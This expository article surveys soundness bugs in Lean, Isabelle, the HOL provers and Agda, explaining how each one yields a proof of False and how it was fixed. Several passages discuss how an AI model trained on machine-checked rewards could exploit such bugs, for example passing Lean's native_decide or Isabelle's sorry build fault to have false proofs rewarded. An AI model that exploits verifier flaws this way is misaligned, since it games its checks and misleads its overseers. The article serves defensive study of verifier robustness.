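Carneiro found a different kind of bug while trying to prove parts of Lean4Lean correct. Lean stores a 64-bit field of precomputed facts with every term. Twenty of those bits record how far out the term's unbound variables reach, and a value of 0 means that it has none. The kernel uses this number to skip unnecessary substitutions, since substituting for a variable doesn't change a term with no unbound variables.

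A 20-bit field can overflow if a term is nested deeply enough. Lean's code tested for this, but it only printed an error message and continued with the default value, 0. That value wrongly marks the term as having no variables, which turns on every shortcut.

Universe levels had a variant of the same bug. The level max(0, u) equals u. Carneiro's example applies this operation 2²⁴ times, which leaves the value unchanged but nests u so deeply that the kernel no longer detects the variable. The kernel then treats the result as the same for every u, so it can equate universe 0 with universe 1, which breaks the hierarchy that prevents Girard's paradox.

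No one had run into this bug in practice. Carneiro found it because he could not prove a theorem about the code, and he worked backwards from that failure to a contradiction. The developers fixed the bug by making the program crash on overflow.

### A number that was not a number

On 4 January 2026, Hanson posted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). A metaprogram took the negative integer −2³², relabelled its representation in memory as a natural number, and sent a definition containing it to the kernel. No natural number has that representation, and under the kernel's fast comparison the "number" was neither at most 2⁶³ − 1 nor greater than 2⁶³ − 1. The theorem follows from this contradiction. The proof's list of axioms had a single entry, one of Lean's standard axioms.

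The proof also passed lean4checker, which reruns the official kernel on compiled files, and SafeVerify, which compares a submitted proof with the statement it was meant to prove. Both read Lean's compiled files, which are nearly raw images of memory and preserved the malformed object. Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for judging untrusted proofs, first writes everything out as text. This turned the object into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, and the proof failed.

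SafeVerify's maintainer, who posts as GasStationManager, released a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's post. SafeVerify now looks for definitions marked "unsafe" before it replays the proof, because the replay had been silently dropping them.

The participants disagreed about whether the kernel was at fault. GasStationManager thought that a kernel with its own number arithmetic should make that arithmetic robust. Henrik Böving, who works on Lean and wrote Comparator, called the numbers "a red herring". The kernel assumes that Lean's normal operations built every object it receives, and someone who can place arbitrary data in its memory can probably break that assumption in many other ways. Böving thought that the everyday Lean program is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts for speed, and that its weaknesses against an adversary are "likely unfixable or very hard to fix".

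That division of labour is reasonable for mathematicians, but not for anyone who pays for accepted proofs. Hanson noted that someone could in principle have used the trick to collect bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a website that rewards formal proofs. Its operator replied that the site used play money because of doubts about its robustness.

### Proofs by compiled code

The tactic `native_decide` is for theorems that come down to a long calculation with a yes-or-no answer. It compiles the calculation, runs it, and accepts the theorem if the answer is yes. This is faster but, as with Rocq's native compiler, it enlarges the trusted base, adding the compiler and all the machine code behind Lean's library. Users can also attach their own replacement code to a definition, and Lean does not check that the two agree. Carneiro therefore describes the feature in general as "unsound by design". Mathlib,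 Lean's main mathematics library, avoids it.

In October 2023, *soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023) showed that Lean did not always disclose a proof's dependence on compiled code. It gave a proof of False that used compiled code but listed no axioms. The proof relied on a function that asks the operating system for a random byte and returns true if the byte is at least 128. In Lean's logic, a function without inputs has a single value, but the compiled version could return false on one run and true on the next. The kernel accepted both results, which contradict each other, and the proof worked about one time in four.

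Scott Morrison responded by adding an axiom named `trustCompiler`, which every such proof would have to list. The first version of the axiom stated False, so anyone could have used it to prove anything. Morrison soon changed it to a true statement.

Participants in Rute's discussion built another contradiction from Lean's internal count of the work it has done, which rises between two calls that the logic treats as identical. The contradiction needed only common tactics inside a single proof, so an AI model that writes nothing but proofs could have produced it. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reports a contradiction from a 64-bit number that the kernel evaluated to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code evaluated to 1. Böving had a fix within five hours.

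Cameron Zwarich, who was working on one of these repairs, wanted a plan for all the known `native_decide` bugs that prioritized the ones AI models were likely to hit in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Rute warned people who write their own filters that banning the word `native_decide` is not enough, because Carneiro's proof reached the compiler through a lower-level function without using the tactic.

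### A slice both empty and full

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published the most entertaining case, in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its researchers had been trying out a code-review method with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 when they found a fault in the function that Lean uses to cut a piece out of a string. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Take the string "a truly marvelous proof" and ask for a piece one byte long at an astronomically large position, far beyond the end.
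2. Lean's logical definition of the function returns the empty string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proves that the piece is empty.
3. The compiled function returns the whole original string. With `native_decide`, one can prove that the same piece is "a truly marvelous proof".
4. An empty string now equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction.

The kernel evaluated the definition correctly in step 2. The false equation in step 3 came from the compiled code, and Lean accepted it only under an axiom stating that the compiled result is right. This axiom has `native_decide` in its name and is listed for the "proof" alongside Lean's three standard axioms. Trail of Bits therefore writes that the fault is not a kernel soundness issue. It is still a soundness bug in the broad sense, because Lean displayed a checkmark next to the theorem. A trainer who only tests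 whether the file compiles without errors would have rewarded the false proof, which rejecting every proof with a non-standard axiom would have prevented.

The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The Lean team merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it. This kind of slicing had produced odd results before. Cha (2024), in *the way String.extract handles invalid byte positions*, had asked why a cut through the middle of a Korean letter returned the entire string, and Sebastian Ullrich answered "garbage in, garbage out". That rule is defensible for a programming language, but in a proof assistant the definition and the compiled code must also return the same result, even for invalid input.

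### The record claimed in March 2026

In March 2026, Lean's developers claimed that every known soundness bug in the kernel had been in an addition of this sort, and that an independent checker had caught each one. Six of the cases above involve the kernel and predate the summer of 2026.

| Failure | Where the fault lay | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder by zero, 2021 | built-in arithmetic | Lean 4 had no complete second checker yet |
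| Arithmetic bug, 2022 | built-in arithmetic | nanoda rejects the proof |
| Random byte, 2023 | use of compiled code | lean4checker rejected it by accident |
| Square of a degree, 2025 | built-in arithmetic | unknown |
| Overflow | precomputed facts about terms | unknown; Lean4Lean uses the same data |
| Malformed number, 2026 | built-in arithmetic, or the memory it reads | export to text removed the number |

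The first half of the claim holds up well, since all six faults are in code that exists for speed. A seventh case fits less well because it concerns the unfolding of definitions, one of the kernel's basic tasks. If a term gave a constant the wrong number of universe levels, the official kernel corrupted its own memory. A regression test for this flaw is on the *always-decline* page of the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on valid and invalid proofs. The test was made with a pre-release of Lean 4.29.0, so the flaw probably became known at about the time of the developers' claim. Memory corruption alone is not a proof of False, but it can be worse than one, as with Rocq's array bugs.

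There is some evidence that a second checker would reject known bad proofs, but none of these bugs came to light through a disagreement between checkers. Lean 4's redesign had made the old external checkers unusable, and when Carneiro presented Lean4Lean in March 2024 as the first complete replacement, a Rust checker was still on the way. Nanoda's result on the 2022 proof therefore presumably comes from a later rerun. Lean4checker is not independent, because it uses the official kernel, and it rejected the random-byte proof only because it could not run compiled code. Carneiro thought it should have accepted the proof and listed the axiom.

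Independent checkers have bugs too. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes how nanoda once compared the computation rules in a submitted file with themselves instead of deriving its own. Combined with nanoda's shortcut for numbers, this made it possible to prove False. Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the July 2026 bug in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

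The developers' claim also covered only known bugs. The faulty equality cache was already in version 4.28.0 and, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, was still in 4.33.0. This bug fits the claimed pattern, since the cache exists for speed and nanoda rejects the bad proof. But in March 2026 nobody had yet written that proof, so no checker had rejected it.

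## What went wrong in Isabelle and the HOL provers?

Isabelle and the HOL provers implement a simpler logic than Rocq or Lean. Their kernels need neither universes nor a termination check for recursive functions, because code outside the kernel builds inductive types and recursive functions from simpler pieces and proves that they behave as intended. Most known soundness bugs in these systems concern definitions, which add new facts without a proof.

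The record is patchy. Some of the oldest cases are undated and known only because people who worked on the systems remember them.

| What went wrong | System | When it became known | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different terms counted as equal | early LCF | undated | Paulson's recollection |
| Definitions with stray variables | HOL88 | undated | recollection |
| Definitions with stray type variables | early HOL | undated | later papers |
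| Circular overloaded definitions | Isabelle2005 | 2005 | published paper |
| Flaw in the repaired overloading check | Isabelle2013-2 | by 2014 | published paper |
| Circular definition through a type | Isabelle | 2015 | published paper |
| Evaluator that ignored types | Isabelle | 2025 | change to the source code |
| Builds that accepted unfinished proofs | Isabelle2025-1 | January 2026 | release announcement |

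### Why a good definition is harmless

The definition `double x = x + x` gives the prover an unproved equation, but it is harmless because substitution can eliminate it. Replacing every `double t` in a proof with `t + t` turns the definition into `x + x = x + x`, which needs no assumption, and leaves a proof without the new name. If the original proof ended in False, so does the new one, since False does not mention `double`, and the old axioms must already have been contradictory. Logicians call such an extension conservative, meaning that it adds no new theorems about the old vocabulary.

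Substitution works only under four conditions. The name must be new, or a user could define c as 0 and then again as 1. The right side of the definition must not mention the name, or a user could define c as "not c". Every variable on the right must also appear on the left, and every type variable on the right must appear in the type of the new name. A type variable stands for an arbitrary type, like α in "list of α".

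Early versions of HOL failed to enforce the other two.

### Stray variables in HOL88

Mike Gordon launched the HOL system in 1986. One of its early versions, HOL88, accepted definitions whose right side contained variables absent from the left. Suppose a user wants to define `double x` as `x + x` but types `y + y`. A variable in a HOL theorem stands for any value of its type, so the user can choose y freely:

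```
double 0 = 0 + 0 = 0     (taking y = 0)
double 0 = 1 + 1 = 2     (taking y = 1)
```

Therefore 0 = 2, and False follows. Most of the bugs in Rocq and Lean take some ingenuity to exploit, but a typing error could trigger this one. It is unclear who noticed it or when.

The same mistake with type variables is harder to see, because provers usually hide types when they print a formula. Suppose c is defined as the statement "any two members of α are equal". The right side depends on α, but c is a truth value, so its type does not mention α. Then c is true when α is a type with one member and false when α is the type of truth values, which has two. Both results are about the same constant, so True equals False. If the type of c had to mention α, these would be two different constants and there would be no contradiction.

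Paulson and colleagues call polymorphic definitions "notoriously tricky" and cite inconsistent ones in an early version of HOL as an example, without giving a year.

HOL4 later rebuilt this part of its kernel around a rule by Rob Arthan, according to the release notes for HOL4's *Kananaskis-11* (2017). The rule lets users define a constant by a property alone, such as being a number greater than 5. The user supplies a concrete value, say 7, and a proof that it has the property. The prover then adds only the statement that the new constant is greater than 5, not that it equals 7. Any later proof would still work with 7 in place of the constant, so the rule is conservative. HOL4 now derives its older definition commands from this rule and has removed the previous primitive for defining constants.

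### One name with many definitions

Isabelle allows overloading, where one constant can have a separate definition for each type. The symbol ≤ has one meaning for numbers and another for lists. Isabelle's type classes depend on overloading. For example, once somebody has shown that the complex numbers form a field and a Euclidean space, libraries of results about limits and convergence apply to the complex numbers too.

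Overloading makes the second condition above too strict. The definition of ≤ for lists has to mention ≤ for their elements, so a constant must be able to refer to itself at another type. This is safe when the types get smaller. For example, ≤ for lists of lists of numbers depends on ≤ for lists of numbers, which depends on ≤ for numbers, where the chain ends. The kernel has to distinguish such chains from circular definitions. Overloading also lets a user declare a name before defining it, and other definitions can use the name in between.

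Makarius Wenzel, now Isabelle's main developer, worked out in 1997 when overloaded definitions are safe. But Wenzel's proof was a sketch about an idealised version of Isabelle, and the real system implemented the conditions only in part. In 2005 Steven Obua found that Isabelle accepted circular definitions. The simplest circle of this kind takes two constants, c and d, which the user announces for all types:

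1. Define d, at every type, as c at the same type.
2. Define c, for truth values, as "not d".

Neither definition mentions the constant it defines. Together they make c equal to "not c".

Obua gave a more rigorous and general version of Wenzel's conditions and enforced them with an external termination checker. Wenzel and Florian Haftmann preferred a simpler and stricter test inside the kernel, although it ruled out a few existing theories with ambitious overloading. Ondřej Kunčar found an inconsistency in this test in Isabelle2013-2, although, as Adams notes, that release already contained an attempt to correct the problem from 2005. Isabelle2014 fixed the inconsistency.

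### A circle that runs through a type

Kunčar's best-known discovery, published with Andrei Popescu in 2015, combines a constant with a type definition. In HOL, a user can define a new type by selecting some members of an existing type, provided there is at least one. The contradiction needs three declarations:

1. Announce a truth value c without defining it yet.
2. Define a type T whose members correspond to the set {True, c}.
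3. Define c as "T has two different members".

If c is true, the set is {True, True}, which has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, the set is {True, False}, which has two members, so c is true. Either way c equals "not c".

Isabelle's check tracked only dependencies between constants. The definition of c uses no constant that depends on c. It quantifies over all members of T, but the check did not examine how T had been defined.

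Kunčar and Popescu's new check also follows dependencies through types. It draws an arrow from each defined constant or type to everything its definition mentions, including the types of the variables. The check requires that no chain of arrows goes on forever and that no two definitions of a constant overlap. Here the arrows lead from c to T and back to c endlessly, so Isabelle rejects the third declaration.

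They also proved that these two requirements are enough. The usual consistency proof for HOL constructs a model, which assigns a set to every type and an element of the right set to every constant. Without overloading, one can assign these meanings in the order of the definitions. With overloading, a constant's meaning at one type may depend on a later definition, so Kunčar and Popescu used the order given by the arrows instead. Since every chain of arrows ends, each constant and type can receive its meaning after everything it depends on.

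They first proved that definitions which pass the check cannot introduce a contradiction. They later strengthened this result to show that the definitions are "meta-safe", which roughly means that one can remove them without changing what is provable. This extends the substitution argument for `double` to overloading and type definitions. Isabelle had offered both features together for many years before anyone proved the combination safe.

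### The dispute over whether this was a bug

The discovery caused an argument on the Isabelle mailing list. Makarius Wenzel remarked that the Coq community routinely discussed "genuine logical breakdowns" without much excitement. He said that years of effort to get people on the Isabelle lists to discuss presumed problems professionally had only half succeeded.

Arguably, Isabelle came with no guarantee that overloaded definitions could be safely mixed with type definitions, and the kernel's inference rules were never at fault. Wenzel's 1997 analysis explicitly excluded the combination, and Paulson and colleagues write that Kunčar and Popescu "rediscovered" the danger. Haftmann pointed out in the same debate that the standard reference for combining the two features had been a translation from higher-order logic to set theory by Alexander Krauss and Andreas Schropp. Krauss and Schropp acknowledged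 in their paper that the implementation could not handle one kind of overloading.

But a user could prove False with ordinary definition commands and without adding an axiom, which makes it a soundness bug for anyone who relies on the program to check proofs. Describing the limitation in a research paper doesn't protect users when the system still accepts the definitions. More broadly, Wenzel thought users expected too much. Kubota quotes a December 2016 message in which Wenzel called it wrong to assume that any LCF-style prover is 100% correct, and said that this had not been true in decades.

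### Different terms that counted as equal

Provers have weak points besides definitions. Paulson has recalled an error in an early version of LCF, the ancestor of all these systems, though the account gives no date. The error was in the test for whether two terms are the same apart from the names of their bound variables.

Such a test should accept `λx. x` and `λy. y`, since both are the function that returns its input. It goes through the two terms in parallel and records that x in one corresponds to y in the other. To save time, LCF used a shortcut that treated two subterms as equal, without looking inside them, if they were the same object in memory.

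The shortcut fails for `λx. x` and `λy. x`. Both bodies are the variable x, possibly the same object in memory, but the first function returns its input, while the second always returns a fixed value x from outside the function. With the shortcut, the two functions count as equal. Applying both to 0 then gives 0 = x, and since x may be any number, 0 = 1. The shortcut is safe only if the bound variables in each pair passed on the way have the same name.

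LCF's abstract type of theorems could not prevent this bug, because the faulty code was part of what the type protected. The bug is also one of the few cases in this family where the basic rules for handling terms went wrong. Such errors may be more common than the record suggests. In a thread that Schmalz started on the Isabelle mailing list in January 2012, Mark Adams wrote that most or perhaps all HOL systems had at some stage had problems with difficult term operations such as substitution.

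### An evaluator that forgot the types

The Isabelle proof of False that became known in 2025 also relied on two terms wrongly counting as equal, but the comparison took place outside the kernel, through normalisation by evaluation, a fast way to simplify terms. Isabelle translates a term and the equations for its functions into an ML program, runs the program, and translates the result back into a term. Unlike ordinary execution, this also works for terms with unknowns. Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow (2012) explain in *A Compiled Implementation of Normalization by Evaluation* how the technique became a proof rule in Isabelle.

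The kernel accepts the result without repeating the computation. It does this through an oracle, a mechanism that lets trusted code create a theorem without deriving it from the inference rules. Isabelle records which oracles each theorem depends on, much as Lean lists axioms, so an auditor can reject proofs that use oracles.

The repair was very probably a change to the source code on 4 April 2025, although its description mentions no proof of False. Haftmann (2025), in *represent constants with explicit typargs to avoid false positives for equality approximations*, gives `card UNIV` as the example. `UNIV` is the set of all members of a type and `card` counts the members of a set, so `card UNIV` is the size of the type. The old evaluator represented each constant by a number and discarded its type. A contradiction then needs only three steps:

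1. Take a type with one member and a type with two, and ask the evaluator whether `card UNIV` for the first equals `card UNIV` for the second.
2. If the evaluator has no rule for computing either size, it compares the two expressions as they stand. Both consist of the same two constants, so it applies the rule that everything equals itself and returns True.
3. Prove by ordinary reasoning that the first size is 1 and the second is 2. It follows that 1 = 2.

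ML's type checker could not catch the mistake, because the evaluator puts all values, whatever their type in the logic, into a single ML type. The evaluator also had to reconstruct the missing types afterwards, which it did by giving each constant in the result its most general type and letting type inference fill in the details. In the July 2025 version of the evaluator (Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann 2025, *src/Tools/nbe.ML*), constants carry their types, and two constants count as the same only if their types agree.

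This technique already had a machine-checked correctness proof. In *Normalization by Evaluation*, Aehlig and Nipkow (2025) prove in Isabelle that the result of a successful evaluation is equivalent to the input. But constants in their formal model are plain integers, as they were in the old evaluator, and the model has no types, so two occurrences of `card UNIV` are the same term. The theorem was correct, and the bug came from the difference between the model and Isabelle's logic.

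It is also unclear how long the flaw existed. *Plan for Isabelle2025-1 (December 2025)* (2025) dates the preceding release to March 2025, just before the change, so people who use only official releases would have had to wait until December for the repair.

Evaluation also depends on the ML compiler. Nine days before the December release, *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1* (2025) announced a new version of Poly/ML, the compiler that Isabelle uses, because of a "serious problem" in right-shifting large integers. The announcement described the fault as relevant to code that Isabelle generates from definitions.

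### A release that accepted unfinished proofs

Isabelle2025-1, released on 17 December 2025, had another fault, unrelated to logic, that let unfinished proofs pass `isabelle build`, the command that checks whole projects. Like Lean, Isabelle has a command `sorry` that leaves a gap in a proof. Users may type it while working interactively, but the build is supposed to reject it. In this release, a default setting for displaying results made the build treat its input as interactive, so it accepted `sorry`.

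Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, announced a replacement on 19 January 2026. In the month between the two releases, a trainer who used a successful build as the reward signal would have rewarded a supposed proof of any statement. Exploiting the fault took only the word `sorry`, which a model that had seen ordinary Isabelle files would know. Searching the submitted text for that word would have stopped the obvious cases. Changing the display setting restored the correct behaviour.

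### HOL Zero and the gaps around the kernel

Schmalz asked in 2012 whether any prover offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle/HOL, and when anyone had last seen a soundness bug in Isabelle's inference core. Nobody in the thread gave a date. Adams replied by listing ways an LCF-style prover can mislead its users, most of which bypass the inference rules. The prover may load theorems from disk without their proofs, or fail to keep track of definitions. Users may be able to replace parts of the prover while it runs, and the printer may display a theorem misleadingly.

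Adams had written the prover HOL Zero to close most of these gaps. It is a basic system, meant largely for rechecking proofs from other provers. He offered $100 to anyone who found a new soundness-related vulnerability, and published a list of all known ones, including those he discovered himself. He asked the developers of other systems to publish theirs too.

HOL Light has a tiny kernel, but that was not enough to guarantee soundness. Its users write proofs in OCaml, the language its kernel is written in, and some features of OCaml broke the kernel's protection. One feature let programs change the characters of a string in place. HOL Light stored the names of constants as strings, so a user's program could briefly rename True to False, have the kernel produce a theorem, and change the name back. In a 2016 paper, Adams proved False this way without leaving a trace in the prover's state.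 Newer versions of OCaml make strings immutable by default.

Another gap is an OCaml function that lets a program treat any value as having any type, including the type of theorems. A user can also load a counterfeit kernel whose theorem type has the same name as the real one. Isabelle is less exposed because its dialect of ML has neither mutable strings nor arbitrary conversions between types.

John Harrison's consistency proof for the HOL Light kernel addresses none of this, as Adams pointed out, since it covers only the logic and its rules. (A later clone of HOL Light, the subject of *Candle* (2025), comes with a correctness proof that extends to the machine code.)

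These gaps mattered more once people earned money for accepted proofs. The Flyspeck project, which verified the Kepler conjecture, divided its main text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. Contributors sent in HOL Light scripts, which could contain any OCaml code. The project accepted a script if it added no axioms and stored the agreed theorem under the agreed name. A proof that used the string trick would have met both conditions. Adams printed a short extract from Flyspeck, altered so that HOL Light proved a false statement about angles, and challenged expert readers to work out how. The alteration is not easy to spot among ordinary-looking proof code.

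### Theorems that look like other theorems

A misleading display can deceive a reader even if the theorem is correct. HOL Light did not show types, so a theorem that any two things are equal could appear without any sign that it applied only to a type with one member. A program could also create a variable with any name, including one that looks like part of a formula. Adams constructed a theorem that HOL Light displayed as "there is an x such that every y equals x", but it stated only that some x equals a variable named "for every y, y".

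Isabelle and Coq had similar problems with irregular or overloaded names. A second checker may not help, since its printer could have the same weakness. A checker that compares the stored theorem with the stored goal, without printing either, avoids the problem.

### Do such bugs spoil real work?

Paulson told Schmalz in the 2012 thread that he had never seen a prover's soundness bugs ruin a piece of work, but that unrealistic models, wrong axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties had ruined many. Wenzel thought the remaining gaps in Isabelle could easily be closed if they mattered in practice.

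Users of PVS, a prover without an LCF-style kernel, had made a similar argument in 1998. People had found several proofs of true = false in PVS, and these users expected more such bugs. They kept using it partly because they knew of only one case where someone had run into a known bug by accident. Paulson and colleagues later replied that users deserve "a much higher standard of correctness than this".

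Adams replied to Paulson that if formal proof became a business, companies would outsource it, and commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit soundness bugs deliberately. The experience of honest academics would then be a poor guide to the risk, as it is for AI models trained on machine-checked rewards.

HOL4's release notes contain examples of both kinds of problem. The notes for HOL4 (2021) report a soundness bug in HolyHammer, a tool that translates HOL4 problems for external automatic provers. HOL4 reconstructs the proofs these provers find through its own kernel, so a bad translation should cause a failed proof rather than a false theorem. HOL4 (2024) changed the kernel to support faster computation, the kind of addition that has caused much of the trouble in Rocq and Lean. For the version announced in August 2025, Michael N. (2025) lists only one fixed bug, a tactic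 that could run forever.

The 2021 notes also correct HOL4's definition of arithmetic with infinite values. Under the old definition, plus infinity added to minus infinity and plus infinity minus itself both equalled plus infinity. Textbooks leave these cases undefined. The old definition was conservative, so it could not have led to a proof of False, and there was no reason for a kernel to reject it. But anyone who read a theorem about such sums in the textbook sense could have been misled.

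## What went wrong in Agda?

Agda is both a proof assistant and a testing ground for new type theory. Researchers add features to its one large type checker, often as experimental options, and no smaller kernel rechecks the result. To judge whether a proof of False in Agda reveals a bug, one therefore needs to know which options were turned on. For example, `--type-in-type` removes universe levels, which lets users reproduce Girard's paradox.

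Agda's `--safe` option restricts code to the part of the language that is meant to be consistent. The documentation lists 20 features or combinations of features that it rejects, including postulates, which assume a statement without proof, and system calls during type checking, which matter to anyone who checks proofs from strangers. A safe module may import only safe modules. The option blocks known dangers, but it does not check anything a second time, so it does not protect against bugs in the features it still allows.

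A proof of False is a soundness bug if Agda accepts it with `--safe`, but without that flag it may only show that an experimental option is dangerous. The developers handled some soundness bugs by disallowing the affected options under `--safe` instead of fixing the bugs.

| Problem | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every function counts as injective | May 2009 | repair |
| Every type constructor counts as injective | January 2010 | exclusion from `--safe` |
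| An infinite size is smaller than itself | known by April 2020 | exclusion from `--safe` in version 2.6.2 (2021) |
| Large indices | until version 2.6.4 (2023) | repair, with risky combinations excluded from `--safe` |
| Named modules inside `with` clauses | versions 2.5.2 (2016) to 2.8.0 | ban on the combination |
| Postulates under `--safe` | version 2.8.0 (2025) | repair |

### Things that were not injective

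A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Constructors are injective, so if the successors of x and y are equal, x and y are equal too. Pattern matching relies on this. In May 2009 Dan Doel noticed that Agda accepted a short proof that all functions are injective. Applying it to the function that sends every number to 0 proves that 0 = 1. Sicard-Ramírez (2009) replied in *Proof of False* that the bug had been fixed three hours earlier.

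Agda also treated type constructors as injective. A type constructor, such as List, builds a type from something else. On 6 January 2010 Chung-Kil Hur announced that this contradicts excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Doel (2010) quotes Hur's sketch in *Agda with the excluded middle is inconsistent*. The argument adapts Cantor's proof that a set has more subsets than members:

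1. Define a type constructor I that takes any function F from types to types and returns a type, I(F), with no members.
2. If I is injective, different functions give different types. Each type A then equals I(F) for at most one F.
3. Using excluded middle, assign a function to every type A. If A equals I(F) for some F, assign that F. Otherwise assign some fixed function.
4. Define a new function D. To compute D(A), apply the function assigned to A to A itself. If the result is the type with one member, D(A) is the empty type. Otherwise D(A) is the type with one member.
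5. Let A be I(D). The function assigned to A is D, so D(A) is the type with one member exactly if it is not.

Agda does not assume excluded middle, so this is not a proof of False in Agda alone. But most mathematicians use excluded middle freely, and they could not have safely added it to this version of Agda. In *Agda with excluded middle is inconsistent*, the type theorist Thorsten Altenkirch (2010) argued that core type theory should be compatible with excluded middle. Noam Zeilberger suggested that declaring a type constructor might be like declaring an ordinary constructor, a new way of making things, which would justify injectivity. Altenkirch disagreed because, in his view, I(F) is only a name for a type with no constructors, so nothing in it depends on F.

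Others expected Agda to have worse problems. Hur quotes a message from Russell O'Connor, who had tried to extend the argument to an outright contradiction. He failed because Agda had nothing like Coq's propositions, which can range over all types and still count as small. Pitts, a computer scientist at Cambridge, bet that Agda was inconsistent even without excluded middle, and asked for a simple, fixed core theory so that users would not have to "discover" the logical consequences of an implementation. Danielsson, one of Agda's main developers, suspected that another proof of False "would not be too hard" to find.

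Injectivity of type constructors survives as an option that `--safe` rejects.

A related mistake was found much later in an optimisation. According to Agda's source code, the type checker leaves out some arguments of a function when the type of a later argument determines them. But it also left out some arguments that the type did not determine. Suppose a function takes a truth value b and a member of a type T(b), and returns b. If T(true) and T(false) are the same type, leaving out b makes two calls with different results look identical, and true = false follows. The release notes for version 2.9.0, reproduced in Stackage's *Agda*, list this among the consistency issues closed in 2026.

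### An infinite size below itself

Termination checks have trouble with recursive calls that pass through other functions, as when a function on trees uses a general list function to apply itself to every subtree. Sized types address this by recording an upper bound on a value's size in its type. A subtree has a smaller bound than the whole tree, so the check only has to confirm that the bounds decrease.

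Values with no known bound on their size have size ∞. Agda accepted ∞ < ∞ so that one such value could contain another. This is convenient, but it breaks the check's assumption that sizes cannot decrease forever. Recursion on sizes proves that every size is well founded, yet ∞ is smaller than itself, so False follows much as it does from the tree that contains itself.

This was publicly known by April 2020, when Pitts (2020) wrote in *Nat Fuel vs Sized Types (and other Sized Type questions)* that his group had become less enthusiastic about sized types after learning that one could prove true = false. Asked whether this also worked under `--safe`, he said yes and attached an example. Danielsson did not think anyone was working on a fix. An earlier edition of Agda's documentation shows that `--safe` then excluded sized types only when combined with `--guardedness`, an option for infinite data.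 That combination allowed a type to be both inductive and coinductive, so its members had to be finite but could also be infinite.

In October 2020 Vlad Rusu found that a slightly wrong definition of sized natural numbers also led to a proof of False under `--safe`. Rusu (2020) explained in *slightly wrong sized datatype definition leads to proof of False* that the proof built on the earlier bug about well-founded induction. Jesper Cockx fixed this variant within five days, but Rusu considered ∞ < ∞ the more serious problem and wondered how removing it would affect existing code, including infinite data types in the standard library. In *any known proof of ⊥ that does not syntactically use ∞*, Cockx (2020) found only one open report about sized types that did not obviously involve infinity, and thought that report was already out of date.

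The developers then removed sized types from the safe subset, citing four soundness issues in the release notes for Agda 2.6.2. According to the current documentation, sized types still lack some checks against inconsistent uses. Removing them protects people who rely on `--safe`, but proofs that need sized types can no longer be checked with that option.

### When equality proofs are not unique

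Agda's usual pattern matching lets users prove K, the rule that the only proof of x = x is the trivial one, `refl`. K conflicts with univalence, a principle from homotopy type theory, though K looks harmless because `refl` is the only constructor of equality proofs. Under univalence, any one-to-one correspondence between two types gives an equality between them, and converting a value along this equality applies the correspondence.

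The type of truth values corresponds to itself in two ways, one that leaves true and false alone and one that swaps them. Univalence turns the swap into a proof that the type equals itself. By K, this proof is `refl`. Converting true along the proof from the swap gives false, while converting it along `refl` gives true, so true = false.

Cubical Agda is a variant of the language for homotopy type theory. Univalence is a theorem in it and contradicts K, so `--safe` rejects Cubical Agda's compatibility option when it is combined with K. The option `--without-K` restricts pattern matching so that users cannot prove K. Users can still recover K in other ways, such as with the primitive function `primEraseEquality`, so `--safe` also has to reject that function in combination with `--without-K`.

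The termination check can also depend on K. A value smaller than a function's argument may no longer be smaller after conversion along an equality, as in Rocq's clash with propositional extensionality. Agda's check is stricter under `--without-K`, and it rejected some simple recursions until version 2.9.0 relaxed it.

Another conflict involved indices, the values that a type mentions, such as n in "lists of length n". Normally a constructor may not store anything too large for the universe level of its type. With large indices, Agda makes an exception if the index already determines the stored value, on the grounds that storing it adds no information. But the termination check could treat the stored value as a smaller part of the whole and allow recursion on it. These two rules are inconsistent together, though each has a plausible justification. According to its release notes, Agda 2.6.4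 fixed this, and `--safe` now rejects large indices combined with either `--without-K` or this kind of recursion.

Version 2.6.4 also banned all recursion on proofs of propositions in Prop, a universe where any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. Recursion is risky there because a proof can equal one of its own parts. But the ban was too strict, and according to Agda's release notes, the developers withdrew it in version 2.6.4.1.

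A related flaw lasted until version 2.9.0. When Agda matches patterns, it discards any case that would require x = c(x), where c is a constructor, because a finite value cannot contain itself. However, users can mark a constructor's argument as irrelevant, so that two values that differ only in that argument are equal. Suppose a type has a constructor `start` and a constructor c with an irrelevant argument, and let x be c(`start`). Then c(x) differs from x only in the irrelevant argument, so x = c(x) is true. Agda still discarded the case as impossible, which left no cases to prove and allowed a proof of False. The repaired rule takes irrelevance into account.

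### Ordinary features under --safe

The clearest recent failure of Agda's safe subset needed only local modules and `with`, a common way to split a proof into cases by the value of an expression. Agda implements `with` by replacing the expression with a new variable, including in the types of earlier assumptions, and then checking each case separately.

If a user defined a named module inside such a case, the module inherited the surrounding assumptions as parameters, with the types they had inside the case. But the module was also visible outside the case, where Agda used a parameter list that no longer matched, so users could supply arguments of the wrong type. A module with a parameter of type False is harmless as long as nobody can supply that argument, since its contents only show what would follow from False. If Agda accepts an argument of another type, a user can use the module to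 prove False.

The bug entered Agda in version 2.5.2 in 2016 and lasted almost ten years. The release notes do not name its finder. The developers fixed it in version 2.9.0 by making Agda reject named modules in these clauses, with or without `--safe`, rather than by correcting the parameter list. Unnamed modules are still allowed because code outside the clause cannot refer to them.

Another bug took no skill to exploit. Agda 2.8.0, released in July 2025, accepted postulates inside `let` expressions under `--safe`, so a user could assume any statement there and the file would still pass as safe. For a trainer who relied on `--safe`, this would have been as bad as the fault that made Isabelle's build accept `sorry`.

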